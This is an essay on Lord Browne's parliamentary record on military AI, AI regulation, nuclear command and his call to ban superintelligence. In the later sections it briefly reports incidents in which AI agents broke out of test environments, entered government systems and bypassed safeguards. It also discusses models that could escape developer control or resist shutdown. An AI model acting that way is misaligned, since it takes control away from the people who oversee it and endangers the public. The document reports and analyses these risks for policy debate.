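
But no version of the amendment required the review to determine who should be held responsible for an unlawful killing. The emphasis on protecting soldiers probably came from the Overseas Operations Bill, where it fitted the subject. Browne could have changed it in the wider Armed Forces Bill, but he kept the request for "favourable legal environments" in the final version. Lord Houghton, who supported all three versions, described the problem better in March than the clause did. He said that personal liability for acts in war would not cease but might become "considerably more opaque".

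### Goldie's objections to a review

Goldie argued that the existing law was enough, because its general principle was "to focus on the action, rather than the tool". She said the law therefore protected personnel equally well whether they used new technology or conventional weapons.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that autonomous weapons operate in a legal vacuum, but an incomplete answer to Browne. A soldier's wrongdoing often depends on what she could have known about the tool. A rifleman can see whom he is aiming at, but someone who launches a drone to search for targets may never see the person it kills. Goldie also relied on the legal review of every new weapon, which examines the tool.

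Her other objection was practical: a review would be "only a snapshot" of a subject that moved too quickly, and staffing it would take people away from writing the rules that the forces needed. In Committee, Browne conceded the first point, agreeing that any report would soon go out of date, but said that Parliament still needed some regular way to engage with the subject.

At report stage he was less accommodating. He denied that a review would slow the work down, since it was "just a compilation of the things that the Government ought to be doing anyway". He did not care about the three-month deadline, but he demanded a promise that the work would be done and done transparently. He also said he had never meant the review as a one-off.

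The clause still asked for a single report. Browne had fifteen days between the two debates to ask for an annual one, which would have met the "snapshot" objection and matched what he said he wanted. Diverting staff was a fair concern in late 2021, while officials were finishing the defence AI strategy, but it would have been a poor reason to refuse a yearly report once they had finished.

Browne also objected to the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement", which Goldie had explained in Committee as control in real time or through limits set in advance. He produced a December 2017 letter in which the Foreign Office said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them". He asked why ministers had stopped saying this. Lord Coaker, speaking for Labour, asked when Parliament had debated such a change.

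Goldie said that the ministry would decide the right kind of human involvement case by case, and she did not repeat the old assurance. She also complained that it was hard to debate lethal autonomous weapons without a definition of them. Her approach makes sense for weapons as different as a ship's missile defence and a drone that hunts infantry, but it leaves Parliament unable to tell in advance what the ministry would refuse to build.

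### Parliament's oversight

Much of Browne's last speech was about who would control the people who wanted these weapons. He had been listening to a *Times* podcast in which General Sir Richard Barrons, a former head of Joint Forces Command, called AI "potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons". Barrons also thought the technology was unstoppable and that Britain had to invest in it. Browne sent the podcast to Goldie, but security restrictions on her ministry computer prevented her from opening it.

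Browne cited the United States, which by his account spent most of a decade after 1945 deciding that civilians should control nuclear weapons. The example supports civilian control in general, but the comparison has limits. A prime minister can personally authorise the use of a few nuclear missiles, but nobody could do so for thousands of cheap drones. Politicians would have to exercise control earlier, when they decide which weapons to buy and what limits to set.

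In each of the three debates, Browne asked the government to publish its Article 36 reviews. He wanted the politicians who spent taxpayers' money on weapons to be able to see that the weapons were lawful, and he said that the United States and others published their reviews. He did not always make clear whether he meant the findings on particular weapons or the procedure, which the ministry had described in a public guide in 2016. The findings matter more, but some would reveal what a weapon can and cannot do, which is a reason to publish summaries with the sensitive parts removed. Goldie repeatedly said that the reviews were rigorous but never explained why they were secret.

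Browne also distrusted assurances because in 2013 he had read *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*, a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. He told peers that, according to the report, the United States had no weapons system that could resist cyber attack, and that the same was true of its allies. This somewhat overstated the report, which concluded that the country could not be confident that its critical computer systems would work under attack from a sophisticated opponent. But he was right that the Pentagon's own testers had broken into systems with tools downloaded from the internet. If an enemy can do the same to an autonomous weapon, the person who launched it may not have decided whom it killed.

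Browne took the report to defence ministers that year and asked whether they had read it. He said in 2021 that he had yet to meet one of that generation who had. This is a former minister's anecdote about his successors, most of them from the other party, so it is weak evidence that ministers in general could not control the weapons' military advocates. But it helps explain why he would not accept assurances that experts were dealing with the matter.

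### What followed

Browne withdrew every version. He could have forced a vote on 23 November, and he had the support of two former chiefs of the defence staff and the Liberal Democrats' main speaker on AI. But it was late in the evening, few peers were left in the building, and he had already told Goldie he would not do so. Neither 2021 Act requires the review he wanted.

The ministry published its Defence AI Strategy in June 2022, together with a policy on the responsible use of AI. The policy sets out principles for people who build and use AI systems, including that human responsibility must be clearly established. It also rules out weapons that select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement. In November 2024 the ministry issued internal rules, JSP 936, which require project teams to assess the ethical risks of their systems and senior officers to oversee the responsible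 use of AI.

These documents provide some of the guidance Browne had asked for. They give the ministry a procedure for deciding who is responsible for a system while it is being developed and used. They do not establish whom a court would convict after an unlawful killing, extend the 2021 Act to drone crews in Britain, or open the Article 36 reviews to Parliament. They are only policy, so a minister can change them without a vote. Peers who want to know how the rules work in practice still have to rely on questions, debates and select committees, as Browne did.

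The next Armed Forces Bill, which was in the Lords in June 2026 (Hansard, *Armed Forces Bill*, 2026), was a chance to put some of this into law. The list of amendments dated 23 July contained nothing similar to Browne's clause.

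## AI regulation, public consent and superintelligence

Browne's 2021 amendments were about weapons and soldiers, but on 8 November he briefly turned to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn any intellectual task a person can. He thought AGI hypothetical but likely. He had just agreed with Baroness Goldie that a report on military AI would soon go out of date, and said that for the same reason he wished people would stop talking about a "race" for this technology. Some senior officers did, though "thankfully no British ones". He argued that a race needs a finishing line, and nobody knows of one here. People might believe they had reached the line, he said, while the machine "runs on and looks back at us and laughs" (Parallel Parliament).

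The remark was half a joke, and Browne did not ask Goldie to respond to it. But it contains the argument that countries race to gain an advantage, and the winner may gain nothing if it cannot control what it has built. He did not make that argument in full until 2026, after he had left the House.

### The questions of July 2023

In the debate on advanced AI of 24 July 2023, Browne called AI "a potentially existential risk" and compared it to climate change. He did not explain how AI might endanger humanity. He used the comparison mainly to point out that both problems cut across government departments.

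Browne denied that ministers had to choose between strict regulation and innovation. He argued that companies already expected more comprehensive rules, so clear signals of what was coming would help them plan and invest, even before Parliament legislated. The Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, had said a month earlier that he wanted Britain to help lead the world in regulating AI. Browne asked how Sunak could shape an international framework when Britain's own was "still largely hypothetical". He also asked when Parliament would have time to consider one.

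Viscount Camrose, the Conservative minister who replied, called the government's March white paper on AI regulation a first step. He said ministers were "unafraid to take further steps if needed", but gave no date for legislation (Parallel Parliament (2023)). On international leadership, he pointed to the AI safety summit that Britain was to host later that year.

Browne got a clearer answer about coordination within government. He wanted clear lines of accountability in Whitehall because the government expected to use AI in everything from health policy to intelligence gathering. He cited the Dutch tax authority, which had used an algorithm that helped it wrongly accuse thousands of families of benefit fraud. He also asked about a proposal by Tony Blair and William Hague that the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government team working on the most capable models, should report directly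 to the Prime Minister. Camrose said that the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, would report to both the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary.

The taskforce grew into the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government. The government's other arrangements for AI have been less stable. Andy Burnham's new government disbanded the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2026, and peers pressed it to say what would happen to AI strategy and funding, as *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported that July.

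Browne's last question was about public consent. By his account, the Defence AI Strategy of 2022 promised to restrict AI-enabled weapons to what the British public would tolerate. But the ministry had never consulted the public on the strategy, so he asked how ministers would find out what those limits were. His own research suggested that tolerance was very hard to measure when people knew little about the subject, and he said that polling by the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation supported this. He also asked what ministers were doing to inform people.

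Camrose replied that the government was determined to use military AI safely and responsibly, since anything else would conflict with "the values of the British public". He was assuming what Browne had asked ministers to find out. The consultation Camrose described, with more than 300 people at meetings and more than 400 written submissions, concerned the white paper and not the defence strategy.

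Browne did not suggest a method either. Poll results would depend heavily on the question. People who object to "killer robots" in a poll may still accept a warship's automatic missile defences. The ministry would learn more by describing particular weapons to a panel of citizens and letting them question officers and critics. Even then, public opinion could add to the legal limits on a weapon but not relax them, because a majority might tolerate something unlawful.

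### Whether regulation helps innovation

Browne returned to regulation on 26 January 2026, when Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, another Labour peer, asked the government about superintelligent AI. In a supplementary question, Browne suggested that the absence of tighter regulation can impede innovation when people confidently expect it. He noted that many AI developers had asked for tighter controls. He asked Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a technology minister, to assure the House that the existing regulatory structures were adequate and to describe how the government kept them under review.

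Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) and TheyWorkForYou both attribute this question to Browne. An export from Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) attributes it to Lord Kennedy, the chief whip, but the speakers' names in that export are misplaced, and it also attributes the minister's reply to Browne.

Lloyd agreed that regulators needed the capacity and expertise to deal with a fast-moving technology. She said the government was helping them to build both and that AISI gave them information. She did not say that the existing structures were adequate, which was the assurance he had asked for.

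Earlier in the exchange she had said that the government wanted to regulate "the vast majority of AI" at the point of use (Westminster Brief), so the medicines regulator oversees AI in medical devices and the Information Commissioner oversees its use of personal data. This approach suits products with a known purpose, because the medicines regulator understands what a safe scanner has to do. It also fits Browne's claim, since a scanner manufacturer may welcome clear rules.

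The policy works less well for a company that is training a very capable model. If the model escapes its developer's control during testing, the harm comes before any hospital or bank has used it, and no sector's regulator is responsible. Lloyd's words "vast majority" allowed for the separate rules on such models that Labour had promised in its 2024 manifesto.

Browne's evidence about innovation was thin. A developer may ask for controls because it fears its own technology, or because it can afford to comply and its smaller rivals cannot. Neither motive shows that rules produce more innovation. On the other side, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of new model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union. The EU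 has a broad AI law and Britain does not, so the difference gives a rough idea of how much such a law might delay or prevent access to new models, although the markets differ in other ways. The British figure suggests that avoiding an AI law does not guarantee prompt access.

Browne's claim is more convincing if it is about using AI rather than inventing it. *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, argued that Britain would benefit from AI only if it spread through the economy, and that it would not spread unless people trusted it. The report listed recent incidents that had damaged trust, in which AI agents had broken out of test environments, entered government systems and bypassed safeguards. A hospital manager who has read about these incidents may be more willing to buy an AI system if someone independent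 has tested it.

Changes in the government's plans for AI legislation have partly tested his advice about early signals since 2023. The King's Speech of 2024 repeated Labour's promise of binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. That September, Browne asked about sexualised deepfakes, and the minister told him that the government had "ambitions" for an AI bill. According to the House of Lords Library, in March 2025 another minister promised a consultation "in due course", and by June ministers were reported to have replaced a short bill with plans for a longer one. In December the Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, said she was thinking about specific areas and not "a big all-encompassing bill". A company that had planned around any of these statements would have had to change its plans, so early signals help business only when the government acts on them.

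### British law on advanced AI in late 2026

As of early December 2026, Britain still has no general AI statute and no legal framework for frontier AI, the most capable models. The Commons committee identified ten gaps, including that the government has no statutory power to obtain a model for testing or to stop its release, and that developers have no general duty to report incidents. AISI relies on developers' voluntary cooperation.

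Ministers seemed for a time to be moving towards legislation. In September a government spokesperson said "we should not assume" the existing framework would always be enough (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far new rules should go and which risks they should cover.

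On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The aim was to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed regulations and a consultation to follow (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith, who opposed the clause, thought it went much further and would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refused. She also thought a developer could come within the law because an energy company used its model. If she is right, the clause would fill some of the committee's gaps, but only for cyber security.

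The government has since said it will seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law. It hopes to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to establish common standards, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, rejected calls for a law on frontier AI and said testing before release should not become a legal duty (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). In 2023 Browne had recommended introducing domestic law first, as he doubted that Britain could shape the world's rules without having its own.

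### AI and nuclear weapons

Browne spent much of his career on nuclear weapons but said very little in the Lords about AI in nuclear command. The AI in Weapon Systems Committee, on which he sat, did recommend in 2023 that the government lead international efforts to ban AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders (UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality*). Drone Wars UK noted that members feared AI would leave less time for decisions in a crisis and make deliberate or accidental nuclear escalation more likely.

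Browne shared responsibility for that recommendation, but he did not mention it when the House debated the report. According to the AI in Weapons Systems Committee's transcript, he also attended its evidence session on AI and nuclear weapons on 15 June 2023 but did not ask a question.

His speeches on nuclear risk focused on cyber attack, which he called "a minor obsession of mine" in October 2018 (Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Threats Debate* (2018)). Officials had told him that Trident was safe because its submarines were cut off from other networks. He replied that the submarines spent long periods in port, connected to other systems, but he did not discuss AI.

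He came closest on 1 December 2022, in a debate on Ukraine. He said the use of nuclear weapons now depended on "autonomous systems and evolving weapons technology" as well as on the temperament of the people in charge (Parallel Parliament's *Ukraine* (2022)). He did not elaborate, but the remark led to a request that Britain follow the United States in holding a "fail-safe" review, a thorough check for ways nuclear weapons might be used by accident or through interference.

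Browne asked for this review again in March 2023, but Goldie would not commit to one. It was Lord Reid of Cardowan, another former Labour Defence Secretary, who raised AI. He worried that it would erode people's ability to override a mistaken launch. Goldie promised that British nuclear weapons would remain under "human political control" at all times, however the armed forces used AI (Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Weapons* (2023)). Labour's Luke Pollard gave the same assurance in May 2025 (Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Weapons* (2025)).

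The assurance covers the decision to launch, but a Prime Minister with sole authority could still act on a false warning. Christopher King, a UN disarmament official, told the committee that attackers might use AI to make an early-warning system report a strike that was not happening. The American review covered warning systems, so a British equivalent could have examined this danger.

A complete ban on AI in these systems is harder to justify than a ban on letting it launch weapons. James Johnson, a lecturer at the University of Aberdeen, told the same session that an American president would have about 30 minutes to respond to a Russian land-based missile and perhaps 15 for one launched from a submarine. AI might help the president make sense of the evidence in that time.

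On 4 February 2026, Browne asked a question about ministers' secrecy on nuclear weapons. The Prime Minister had just told MPs that he had discussed nuclear risks with President Xi of China. Browne welcomed this openness and asked for a debate on preventing the unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons. His question did not mention AI. Baroness Smith of Basildon, the Leader of the House, said she would pass on his comments (Parallel Parliament's *China and Japan Debate* (2026)).

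### The case for banning superintelligence

Browne went much further outside the chamber in 2025, when he signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agreed it could be developed safely and the public widely consented. More than 800 other prominent people signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. His question to Lloyd in January 2026 did not mention a ban.

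He argued for such a ban that June, in an article for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. He is an adviser to ControlAI, which campaigns for the same ban, according to RUSI's *Lord Des Browne*. In the article he was therefore promoting a cause he already worked for, as well as giving his judgement as a former Defence Secretary.

In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Browne compared superintelligence with nuclear weapons, which are instruments that cannot improve themselves, copy themselves or resist being shut down. A superintelligent system could do all three, so he thought it would be an agent and a threat in its own right. He added that nobody knows how to control AI more intelligent than people. Humanity had only narrowly avoided disaster with nuclear weapons, which people could control, and he did not expect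 the same luck with machines that might not obey orders. He wanted Britain to ban the development of superintelligence on its own soil and then build a coalition of states to ban it everywhere.

The distinction between an instrument and an agent is sound, and the incidents described by the Commons committee make it less speculative than it was in 2021. Agents that break out of a test environment are already doing something their developers did not intend. Such agents are still far from being unstoppable, but Browne needed only to show that developers lack a reliable method of control.

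He was less careful with his historical example. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some scientists feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but they went ahead after calculating that this was extremely unlikely. Browne wrote that AI scientists are now telling us "the opposite". Some leading AI scientists are, but others question whether such a loss of control will ever become a serious risk, and nobody can calculate its probability as the physicists did for igniting the atmosphere. This uncertainty may still justify a ban, because the possible loss is so large and a ban could be lifted later.

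A ban would have to specify what it prohibits. Lloyd told peers that people still dispute what superintelligence is and whether it is achievable. Browne described it as vastly more capable than humans in every domain and able to evade their control, but a regulator could confirm that only after somebody had built it. The law would need to restrict something earlier, such as the computing power used to train a model or AI systems that design their successors. Browne did not propose such a restriction, although in 2024 he had criticised ministers for trying to regulate autonomous weapons without a working definition.

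Governments would also have to check that others were complying. Johnson explained the difficulty in June 2023, with Browne present. Inspectors can monitor nuclear material because it is physical, but AI is largely software, changes constantly and has many civilian uses. Training the largest models requires big data centres, which are hard to hide, but a limit on their size would become less useful as developers learned to do more with less computing power. King argued that nuclear states should try to agree limits on AI in nuclear command even if nobody could verify them, because a shared promise would build confidence. That reasoning is harder to apply to superintelligence, because one secret project could defeat the whole ban.

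Reynolds feared that a country which legislated alone would lose access to frontier models, and he saw little point in rules with "no one to regulate", in Constantin's paraphrase. The risk of losing access is greater with rules on testing or selling models than with the ban Browne wanted Britain to start with, because a British company could obey that ban and still buy American AI. But a ban that applied only in Britain would achieve less, since most leading developers are American or Chinese. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, is an important exception, though its American owner could move the work abroad.

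British law can apply to foreign companies that serve British users. In April 2025 Browne asked about AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, most of them on overseas servers. The minister replied that the Online Safety Act applied to any service that posed a material risk to people in Britain, wherever it was based. Parliament could set similar conditions for advanced AI sold in Britain, but it could not stop a company in California or Beijing from training a dangerous system and keeping it for its own use.

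The proposal therefore depends on which governments join the coalition. Browne argued that all governments should be able to agree, since none has an interest in a technology that nobody can control. That is true of governments that believe nobody could control it, but a government that trusts its own engineers, or expects a rival to go ahead anyway, has a reason to continue. The cluster munitions treaty did some good without the United States, Russia or China because every country that joined gave up its own weapons, but a ban on superintelligence without the United States and China would leave most of the danger in place. A British ban would be worth having mainly if it helped persuade those two governments. Browne's only evidence that it might was that Britain had hosted the first AI safety summit and founded the first safety institute.
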